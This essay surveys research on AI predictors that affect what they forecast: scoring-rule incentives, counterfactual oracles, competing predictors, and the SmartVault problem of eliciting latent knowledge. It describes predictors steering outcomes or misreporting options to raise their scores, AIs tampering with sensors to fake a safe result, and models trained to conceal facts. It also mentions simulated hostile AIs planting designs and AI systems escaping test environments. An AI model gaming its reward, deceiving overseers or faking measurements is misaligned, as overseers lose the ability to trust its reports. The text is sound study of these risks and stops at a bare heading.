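People who act on a simulated future may change whether it comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default, so it charges him a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A forecast of where crimes will occur can have the opposite effect if police go there and deter the criminals.

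The sociologist Robert Merton popularised a related term, the self-fulfilling prophecy. According to *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), he defined it as a belief that is false at first and becomes true because of how people respond to it. A performative prediction need never be false, and two very different predictions of the same event can both be accurate.

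### Two accurate forecasts of one bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money this month. If the published figure is 20 per cent, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 20 per cent. If the figure is 99 per cent, most of them hurry to the bank and the chance is 99 per cent.

Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning that they come true when the newspaper publishes them and people react. If *p* is the published forecast and *f*(*p*) is the chance of a run once people have read it, *p* is a fixed point when *f*(*p*) = *p*.

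Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose one forecast over the other, but the predictor's reward may favor one. Developers often reward forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives a predictor the highest expected score for reporting its true expectation, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

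One proper rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

| Published forecast | Score if there is a run | Score if there is no run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ln 0.20 = −1.61 | ln 0.80 = −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 99% | ln 0.99 = −0.01 | ln 0.01 = −4.61 | −0.06 |

The best possible score is zero, so −0.06 is much better than −0.50. A predictor that maximises its expected score would therefore publish the 99 per cent forecast and cause the run, without stating anything false.

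Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. The incentive therefore favours predictable outcomes, whether or not they are harmful. If the calm forecast had been 0.5 per cent, its expected score would have been −0.03, and the same predictor would have kept the bank open. But many bad outcomes are easy to predict. One of Hudson's examples is that a dead person is more predictable than a live one.

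The problem arises only if the predictor takes the effects of its own forecasts into account. Hudson lists several ways this could happen unintentionally. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Competition between companies might favour models whose forecasts happen to make the world more predictable. A model trained only on historical data might also start to steer outcomes once it was in use and detected that people were reading its answers.

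*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for such steering. The testers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model tends to predict simple experiments only when it expects the testers to follow its prediction, it is probably choosing outcomes that are easy to predict.

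### When an inaccurate forecast scores best

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a forecast that is still correct after publication. Their own example of a bank run uses this response:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9)

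The last term is zero at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, so those are the fixed points. A forecast of about 97 per cent has the highest expected logarithmic score, and it makes the actual chance of a run about 94 per cent. This forecast slightly overstates the risk, but it also pushes the bank closer to certain collapse, so its expected score is −0.25, compared with −0.33 for an accurate forecast of either 10 or 90 per cent.

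Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point (a forecast that is accurate once people have responded to it) in which some other forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

The error is small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. Suppose the actual chance moves by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point of change in the forecast. Under the quadratic score, another proper scoring rule, the forecast with the best expected score then differs from the actual chance by at most 0.2 times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. If that forecast is 90 per cent, the error is at most 8 percentage points.

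Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, which is about the error produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The responses were simple linear functions, so the result gives only a rough idea of the errors to expect in practice.

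A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to make the error as small as the designer likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. However, the rewards become impractical, as a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but a few cents for accuracy near one-half. When there are several fixed points, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest, so the forecaster has a reason to prefer one outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

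With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. This matters for simulated futures because viewers usually want to know much more than whether one event will happen.

### Forecasting again after people react

Another approach is to prevent the predictor from accounting for the effects of its forecast. It treats people's latest behaviour as fixed and makes the best forecast for it. People react to the forecast, and the predictor repeats the process with the new data. Companies already do something similar when they retrain a model because its predictions have become less accurate.

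Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast adds a tenth of a point to the chance of heads. A forecast of 70 per cent makes the actual chance 72 per cent. A forecast of 72 per cent makes it 72.2 per cent, and repeated updates soon settle at a fixed point of about 72.22 per cent, which they call performatively stable. A predictor that minimised its squared error while allowing for its own influence would forecast 75 per cent, although the actual chance would then be 72.5 per cent.

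Retraining settles in this way if the forecast's influence is weak enough and the measure of error has certain mathematical properties. Otherwise it may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50 per cent, which cuts the actual chance to 10 per cent. If the forecast is lower, they take the road and the chance is 90 per cent. Retraining would make the forecast alternate between 90 and 10 per cent forever, and no forecast would be correct.

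A fixed point is a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it. One always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. If the chance of a jam fell steadily from 90 to 10 per cent as the forecast chance rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the fixed point would be 50 per cent. That forecast would be accurate, but it would barely help drivers choose a road.

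In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers models that strongly influence the outcomes they predict. He assumes that some part of the outcome, however small, does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a product that a website recommends. He proves that suitably adjusted retraining then converges towards that part, even if the model's influence is far larger. For a bank, that part might be the losses on its loans.

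A process that settles can still settle on a bad outcome. With the three-point response above, a predictor that started at 50 per cent would end at 10, while one that started at 70 would end at 90, and the bank would then probably fail because of an arbitrary starting value. Oesterheld and colleagues still see an advantage, because the predictor has not chosen the outcome to serve any goal.

Good calibration does not guarantee a good outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible expected error. For example, forecasts of 50 per cent could make otherwise predictable events as random as coin tosses, and the forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated.

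*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more serious danger. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive, and doctors therefore withhold intensive treatment that would have saved her. She dies, and the forecast appears correct in the hospital's records.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

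Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, have a design that breaks the link between the reward and the reader. Their counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads, works as follows:

1. The oracle writes an answer, *o*, to a question about a measurable quantity, *F*, such as a company's profit.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, perhaps 1 in 100.
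3. If the answer survives, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true value of *F* and scores the answer.

Let *E* be the erasure event, and let *I<sub>E</sub>* equal 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. With a proper scoring rule *S*, the reward is:

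*R* = *I<sub>E</sub>* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

To find the answer that earns the most, write 𝔼 for an expected value. The reward is zero without erasure, so:

𝔼(*R*) = *P*(*E*) × 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*)

The oracle cannot change *P*(*E*), because the random draw sets it. Nor can its answer change *F* when *E* happens, because nobody reads the answer. What remains is an ordinary forecasting problem in which the forecast has no influence, the condition under which proper scoring rules work. For example, if *S* is minus the squared error, then:

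𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*) = −Var(*F* | *E*) − (𝔼(*F* | *E*) − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

The variance does not depend on the answer, and the squared term is zero only when *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*). The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Every other strictly proper rule gives the same result.

In the bank example, this kind of oracle has no incentive to cause a run, because only a published answer could frighten customers and every published answer scores zero. For the same reason, it has no incentive to write a message that would persuade people to release it. Both conclusions assume that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring system.

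Bengio's Scientist AI can answer the same kind of question by predicting what would happen if the AI had no effect. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) likewise describes a predictor that estimates what would happen if nobody had deployed the system. In one setting, retraining does not change such a predictor, but it does not have the lowest error once people use it.

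### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. If people do see it, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes:

profit = 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast

The baseline is the profit the company would have made without a published forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erased answers. Its error fell to zero on those answers but not on published ones.

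For a company with a baseline of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low for the people who read it. A forecast *o* that remained correct after publication would have to satisfy:

*o* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*

0.4 × *o* = 4.2

*o* = 10.5

A predictor that retrained on published results would move from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually to 10.5.

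The better forecast depends on the reader's purpose. An investor who wants to know what the company will earn needs the forecast of 10.5, while one who wants to know how strong the company is without the publicity needs the forecast of 6. If the oracle published a forecast for every company, its errors would not change how the companies rank, because each company's profit would be 1.3 times its baseline.

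### What erasure costs

The counterfactual oracle learns slowly because only its erased answers are scored. If one answer in 100 is erased, it needs an average of 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers. A town that asked one question a day would wait about 137 years. Erasing answers more often would speed up learning but leave people with fewer answers.

The town would also have to leave each erased answer unread. If the draw erased the forecast for a dangerous storm, officials would have to decide without it, and they would be under strong pressure to read it anyway. An oracle that predicted they would read it would again have an incentive to influence them.

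Officials also could not simply consult a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the first oracle might predict that they would do so, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast. To learn what would happen without any forecast, officials would need an answer conditional on both oracles' forecasts being erased.

The automatic system must also be able to score the answer. For a storm, it could compare the forecast with gauges across the town. The oracle can answer many questions at once, and its reward is the sum of the scores, so in principle it could forecast the water level in every street. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the question "will this medical treatment work" is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, a ministry could get a useful forecast of a new tax only if it sometimes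 introduced the tax without reading the forecast.

Finally, the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. This suits a warning. If an oracle forecasts 40 deaths in a flood and the town evacuates in response, the forecast is useful even though nobody dies. It is a drawback when people need to know what will happen after publication, as the bank's customers do.

### Erasing the answer only in a model

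*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that learns a model of the real world from its observations. From this it builds a second model, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen instead of the oracle's answer. The oracle works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world, then shows that answer to real people. This design doesn't require erasing any real answers.

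The town would therefore receive a forecast before every storm. The oracle would still have no incentive to manipulate its readers, because the people in the planning world never see its answer.

The oracle has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people received an answer to a different question. For example, an answer about next year's harvest contains no information about tonight's flood, so people's behaviour after reading it may be a good guide to what they would do without a flood forecast.

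That inference could be wrong, because people in a town that normally gets a flood forecast might panic at a blank screen. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, real erasures would eventually reveal such a mistake. Holtman's design has no equivalent check because it always provides an answer. Both designs also become harder to interpret if people in the planning world consult another oracle when they see a blank screen.

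### Forecasts of choices

A viewer making a decision needs a separate forecast for each option, and providing these also seems to reduce the problem of performative prediction. If forecasts affect events only through the action people take, the forecast for a given action does not depend on how people respond to it. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, warns that a widely trusted gloomy forecast could cause panic or make people give up. It recommends presenting several scenarios side by side and using conditional statements that begin "if no action is taken".

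Forecasts can influence which action people choose. Suppose a ministry wants to cut road deaths by a fifth. A new speed limit has a 60 per cent chance of achieving this, and a poster campaign has a 1 per cent chance. The ministry will choose whichever plan has the higher forecast chance of success. It can score the predictor only on the plan it chooses, because nobody will know what the other plan would have achieved.

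If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the ministry chooses the speed limit, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67. If the predictor instead gives the speed limit a 0.5 per cent chance, the ministry chooses the posters. The forecast for the posters is accurate and has a better expected score, −0.06. The false forecast is never scored, because the ministry does not try the speed limit. After many such decisions, the predictor would appear very accurate in the ministry's records even though many of the chosen policies had failed.

 

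Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. As Hudson recounts, they proved that if one predictor advises someone who always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the person gets the option they would really prefer. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to tell the predictor which ones are good.

Several forecasters can fail in the same way. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. It pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but knows solar's chance is only one-third.

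If she reports this, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point under the quadratic score for her correct forecast about solar.

### Choosing at random now and then

A forecaster loses nothing by being wrong about an option that nobody will try. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can restore the incentive for accuracy by giving every option some chance of being chosen. The decision maker must also divide the forecaster's score by the chosen option's probability of selection, so that rare choices count for more.

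Suppose the ministry takes the plan with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other plan 5 per cent of the time. It divides the score by 0.95 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the expected scores of the two forecasts, the predictor's total expected score is:

0.95 × *s*<sub>1</sub>/0.95 + 0.05 × *s*<sub>2</sub>/0.05 = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>

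The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing the ministry's choice. Accurate forecasts have a total expected score of −0.67 − 0.06 = −0.73. The false forecast of 0.5 per cent for the speed limit lowers the first term to −3.18 and the total to −3.24.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every topic if the assistant might grade any question and gives more weight to the ones she rarely picks.

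The drawback is that the ministry must sometimes choose the posters even when it knows they will probably fail. Likewise, a town facing a flood would occasionally have to stay put when the forecast shows it should leave. Making such choices rarer reduces the harm, but the predictor then gets very little feedback about the bad options, and each piece must be weighted very heavily. If the ministry chose the posters with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would multiply the predictor's score by 1,000 whenever it did so.

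Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. The expert's reward then depends on how well the result suits the decision maker, who doesn't have to choose at random. But someone has to specify how good each outcome is, and the predictor now has an incentive to bring about the outcomes that score well. This makes it more like an agent, and the viewer learns less about what each option would do.

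### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's alternative is to ask two or more predictors and reward each for doing better than the others. With two predictors, each one's reward is its own score minus the other's:

*R*<sub>1</sub> = *S*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) − *S*(*p*<sub>2</sub>)

*R*<sub>2</sub> = *S*(*p*<sub>2</sub>) − *S*(*p*<sub>1</sub>)

The two rewards always add up to zero. Steering the ministry towards a more predictable plan raises both scores by the same amount, so neither predictor gains. In one version, the ministry believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan and chooses the plan that looks best on those forecasts.

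The table shows what happens when the second predictor is accurate and the first may not be.

| First predictor's forecasts | Plan chosen | First predictor's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 60%, posters 1% | Speed limit | 0 |
| Speed limit 0.5%, posters 1% | Speed limit | −2.51 |
| Speed limit 60%, posters 90% | Posters | −2.22 |

If both predictors understated the speed limit's effect, the ministry would choose the posters and each predictor would earn zero. But either could gain 2.51 by reporting the true figure, because the ministry would believe it and choose the speed limit.

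Predictors are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the ministry takes its preferred option and every forecast for that option is accurate, though forecasts for the other options may be somewhat wrong. Zero-sum rules are the only symmetric scoring rules that can achieve this, so developers would have to build in the competition deliberately.

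The method can also search a large number of options. The decision maker divides them in half, asks for a forecast for each half, keeps the better half and repeats. A billion options would take about 30 comparisons. But the options need to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, so the predictor could still influence what he orders. It could forecast that he will not enjoy his meal, for example, which might lead him to choose something cheap.

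Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition learned to steer the simulated decision maker. They became more accurate about the actions it took but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also removed much of the steering from models that had already learned it.

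The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information. Two copies of one model might make the same mistake about speed limits, and neither would lose points for it. In the experiments, disagreement did not make the predictors dishonest, but Hudson has not extended the proofs to that case or tested the method on real data.

### Futures in which the schools close

Even an accurate conditional forecast can be the answer to the wrong question. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its schools during an influenza outbreak and wants to know whether its hospital will run out of beds. It has 1,000 simulated winters in which officials behave as they have in the past, usually closing the schools when an outbreak is severe and rarely when it is mild.

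| | Hospital full, schools closed | Hospital full, schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 54 of 180 winters (30%) | 10 of 20 winters (50%) |
| Mild outbreak | 2 of 80 winters (2.5%) | 36 of 720 winters (5%) |
| All winters | 56 of 260 winters (22%) | 46 of 740 winters (6%) |

Closing the schools helps in both severe and mild outbreaks. But the hospital is full in 22 per cent of the futures in which the schools close, compared with 6 per cent of those in which they stay open, so closing them appears to make matters much worse to a viewer who compares the two groups. The difference arises because officials closed the schools in response to severe outbreaks, which occur in most of the futures with closed schools.

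To find out what effect closing the schools has, the operator has to close them in all 1,000 winters, however severe the outbreak. The hospital then fills up in 60 of the 200 severe winters and 20 of the 800 mild ones, or 8 per cent of all winters. If the schools stay open in every winter, it fills up in 100 severe winters and 40 mild ones, or 14 per cent.

Selecting futures in which something happens is called conditioning, and making it happen is called intervening. Statisticians write the two probabilities differently:

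*P*(hospital full | schools closed) = 22%

*P*(hospital full | do(schools closed)) = 8%

Both figures are correct and useful. A parent who hears that the schools have closed learns that the outbreak is probably severe, and should put the probability of a full hospital at 22 per cent. An official deciding whether to close the schools needs the 8 per cent figure.

Publishing a forecast is also an intervention. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) makes this point about predictive models, whose predictions help cause the outcomes once the models are in use. Records from before the forecast existed may therefore be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

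A simulator can intervene correctly only if it has learned how severity affects both the officials' decision and the hospital. If it learned from records that listed closures and full hospitals but not the severity of outbreaks, forcing the schools to close in every run could reproduce the misleading 22 per cent. It would also help if the town sometimes chose at random whether to close its schools, because those closures would not depend on severity and the records would show their effect.

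## How a simulated future can mislead the person inspecting it

A simulator can answer the right question accurately and still give its viewer a false picture. Suppose the town's simulator predicts river gauge readings, and someone proposes a flood plan that would jam the gauges with debris. The simulator correctly forecasts low readings and the display shows dry streets, but the houses would flood. This can happen even if the simulation is perfectly isolated and nothing rewards the predictor for misleading anyone.

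### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many motors and other devices that no person could operate them well, so an AI does it in three steps:

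1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A second model, which has learned from people's judgements, rates how good the predicted footage looks.
3. A search program tries many sequences and carries out the one with the best rating.

One sequence of actions might lock a robber out, while another might let him take a diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage is the same in both cases, and the actions are too complicated for a person to follow.

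A read-only SmartVault would still have this problem. If the AI showed the owner the predicted footage and waited for approval, the owner could approve that footage by mistake.

The risk of being misled grows with the difficulty of the task. Suppose one sequence of actions in 100 protects the diamond and one in 10,000 only makes it look safe. About 1 per cent of the sequences that look good are then fakes. If the robbers are so skilled that only one sequence in a million protects the diamond, and the rate of fakes stays the same, 99 per cent of the sequences that look good are fakes. A town that compares evacuating with staying runs much less risk, because nobody found either option by searching for footage that looks good.

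More cameras would help, especially if they were pointed at one another. In the harder case, though, half the sequences that look good would still be fakes even if the extra cameras made fakes a hundred times rarer. Christiano and colleagues also dislike the idea of installing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

Hibbard's viewers could look at streets that no camera covered, but nobody knows how to turn the internal states of a trained network into a reliable map.

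### Asking about what the camera misses

To predict the faked footage, the predictor has to take the fake into account, so it seems to contain the information the owner needs. Extracting that information is an instance of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Scientist AI also faces. The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal signals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases in which they know the answer.

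Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce a reporter that is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own information into an answer, or one that is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers in training, because people are right about the simple cases. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

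In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes for 197 proposals, with $274,000 awarded, including honourable mentions. One winning idea uses a series of robberies in which a screen showing a safe diamond goes up in front of the camera. This takes one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth robbery it takes about two milliseconds and happens between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Engineers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

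The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its information as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would then barely alter the predictor's internal state but greatly alter the world that state describes, so even an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly. Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with a task, but the reporter could pass information to that AI through its choice of words while giving people false answers.

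These counterexamples are imaginary, and the organisation wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. They prove that the proposals could fail, but not how often they would fail in a real network.

### Experiments since the contest

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a testable version of the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Their vault is a list in a short computer program, and the diamond is an item on the list. Lines of code act as a protector and a robber, and three sensors then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. A robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check, while other code makes the other two sensors report a diamond.

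The team trained a language model to predict the sensor readings, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They could use the true answers only for simple programs without tampering. One technique relied on tampering that fooled only some of the sensors. If the shine sensor indicates a diamond and the hardness sensor does not, tampering is likely, so the team trained the detector to recognise such cases. An AI that always fooled every sensor would leave no such examples to train on.

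Several techniques beat simple methods on the diamond programs. The paper is inconsistent about how well they did. In its discussion, they are far below a detector trained on the true answers, but in its summary table, four of them are close to it. On stories in which an AI might fake its company's profits, the best technique was far from perfect. On a test of whether computer programs were correct, the simple methods did better than the new ones. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their data themselves, so they did not test an AI that had learned to tamper.

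Later studies have tried to make language models reveal facts they conceal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. The most effective way to reveal the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model finish it.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that Chinese developers had already trained to avoid or misstate certain subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models altered for the experiment. These models sometimes answer correctly despite that training. The team asked 90 questions and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts. The models became more truthful when they saw examples of truthful answers, when they were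 trained further to be honest on unrelated subjects, or when they continued a plain text instead of replying in a chat. When asked to judge their own replies, the models spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. No technique removed all the false answers.

This is encouraging for viewers, because a model may be able to flag its own false statements. But Casademunt and colleagues could check the answers against known facts about the events of 1989, and nobody has such facts about a simulated storm that has not happened.

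*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of reliable answers by telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then telling it after training that the evaluator is much better. In the SmartVault, this would mean training the reporter with "a guard watching the camera will grade this answer" and later telling it that the grader is someone who can see everything.

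Harris and colleagues tested the idea on one-digit additions, where the training rewarded a model for agreeing with a user's wrong answers. The rate of wrongful agreement was 21.6 per cent with the descriptions of the evaluator and 47.9 per cent without them. In three of the nine training runs, however, the model failed to learn the intended behaviour. In another experiment, the method raised a measure of political balance from about 50 to 65 per cent in models trained on slanted articles, but the model had scored 82 per cent before that training. The paper presents both experiments as small demonstrations, and neither involved a sensor. The problem that the Alignment Research Center hoped to make significant progress on by the end of 2022 is still unsolved.

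### Documents that a simulated AI wrote

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) examines how people could use predictors safely without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It treats a language model as a predictor whose "camera" is the process that collects its training text. A user can specify something the camera would record and have the model predict what else it would record in that case. For example, a town could ask for futures in which an engineering journal describes a storm barrier that costs half as much as today's, and read the article. It cannot ask for futures in which the barrier works, because the camera records only the article.

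The model then has to infer who wrote the article. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to finding the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been human, but by 2022 they were more likely to be computers. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from that period, ended an article it wrote about AI by naming "an AI writer" as the author.

The simulated author may be a powerful AI with hostile aims. It might publish a design with a hidden flaw, or an argument meant to persuade anyone who reads it through a simulation to build something harmful. The simulator can produce such text without having hostile aims or being especially intelligent. Similarly, a person of ordinary ability who did his best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would be a bad source of advice.

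To see how the date matters, suppose the simulator gives these probabilities for the article on the cheap barrier. The figures are invented.

| Date of the article | People produce the design and publish it | A hostile AI plants the article | Chance that the AI wrote the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 years ahead | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| 20 years ahead | 20% | 20% | 50% |

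The last column is the AI's share of the two probabilities combined. For a routine report that is certain to appear anyway, that share would be 0.1 per cent one year ahead but 20 per cent twenty years ahead. Looking further ahead is riskier because more powerful AIs are likely to exist by then. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that simulation is safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist and dangerous if they are likely, so without restrictions it is least useful in the situations where people most need help.

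### Restricting what the viewer asks for

Asking only about near dates leaves less time for someone to build a hostile AI. This works for routine questions, but the table shows that it works less well for the cheap barrier, because people are so unlikely to invent it within a year that an AI becomes a comparatively good explanation for the article. Near dates are also less reassuring than in 2023, because an accurate simulation of next month has to include AI systems like those that got out of their test environments in 2026.

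The viewer could instead add a condition that makes advanced AI unlikely, such as a solar flare or a war that destroys computer chip factories. The town would then read what engineers write after twenty years without new chips. But the viewer can specify only reports of the war, and a sufficiently powerful AI could fake those. If the simulator gives such a war a probability of 1 in 10,000, and gives 1 in 1,000 to a hostile AI that already exists and would fake the reports, the AI is the explanation in about 91 per cent of the futures that contain the reports. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the AI knows which reports the viewer will ask for. That is a demanding assumption, but even without it the viewer would need to know what probability the simulator gives each explanation.

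A simulator trained only on records from before powerful AI existed, and asked only about that period, would be less likely to simulate a world that already contains such an AI. But it would lack recent data and be useless for forecasting next week's storm.

Another restriction is to ask only for human work. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns to predict only what people write. The filter would have to catch almost all of that text, and nobody can be sure that the model would learn the intended rule. Even if it did, a simulated AI could persuade a simulated person to publish the AI's design under his own name.

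Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking for less. The town might request a barrier that a good team of engineers could plausibly design by the given date, then gradually raise its demands and stop when the answers no longer improve. This is the easiest restriction to apply, but it rules out designs that human engineers couldn't produce, which are much of what people want from an advanced simulator.

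*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) proposes screening simulated worlds before running them in full. In this method, called partial simulation extrapolation, a weaker simulator first produces a rough version of the requested world. It then simulates an evaluator, who decides whether the stronger simulator may run the full version. The weaker simulator is supposed to be too limited to contain a dangerous AI, but the same limits may make it portray one badly. An AI that looks harmless in a rough simulation could also behave very differently in a detailed one. Marks acknowledges both problems and reports no experiments.

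None of these restrictions ensures that the viewer gets a real forecast. When Hubinger and colleagues gave an earlier OpenAI model newspaper articles dated after 2022, it often classified them as fake, even when it had classified the same articles as real with earlier dates. If asked for a newspaper from 2050, such a model may produce the kind of fake that someone today would write. Training on text labelled with its true date and source might correct this.

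Simulated people can also distort the result. If a company made its decisions by repeatedly simulating an interview with a famous chief executive, the simulated executive might realise from the questions that he was in a simulation. His answers would then no longer match the real person's.

Running an ensemble raises the chance that the viewer will see an AI's work. If each run independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a hostile AI's article, about 10 of 1,000 runs will contain one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing answers from similar runs and taking the majority view, which would outvote a few bad articles. This fails if the same hostile AI is likely to appear in each run, or if reading a single article is enough to do harm.

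The choice of runs matters too. Five runs drawn at random would include one of those 10 articles about 5 per cent of the time. But if a program displayed the five most impressive designs, all five might come from those 10 articles.

### Five runs out of a thousand

Selection can mislead viewers even if no run contains a hostile AI or a faked reading. Suppose a ministry simulates a new tax 1,000 times, and the economy does badly in 100 of the runs. Parliament has time to watch five. If an official draws them at random, the chance that all five turn out well is:

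(900/1,000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) = 0.59

Parliament would therefore see no bad outcome 59 per cent of the time. If the official chooses the five runs, he can decide whether Parliament sees a bad outcome. Every run he shows is a genuine result of the simulation, so checking the runs one by one would not reveal that he had selected them.

He could also show five good runs of the new tax beside five bad runs of the old one, even if both taxes do badly equally often. Or he could show only the prosperous capital from a run in which the ports are in decline. Nobody could watch every future in a large simulation, so viewers depend on someone to select what they see.

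### Drawing the runs at random

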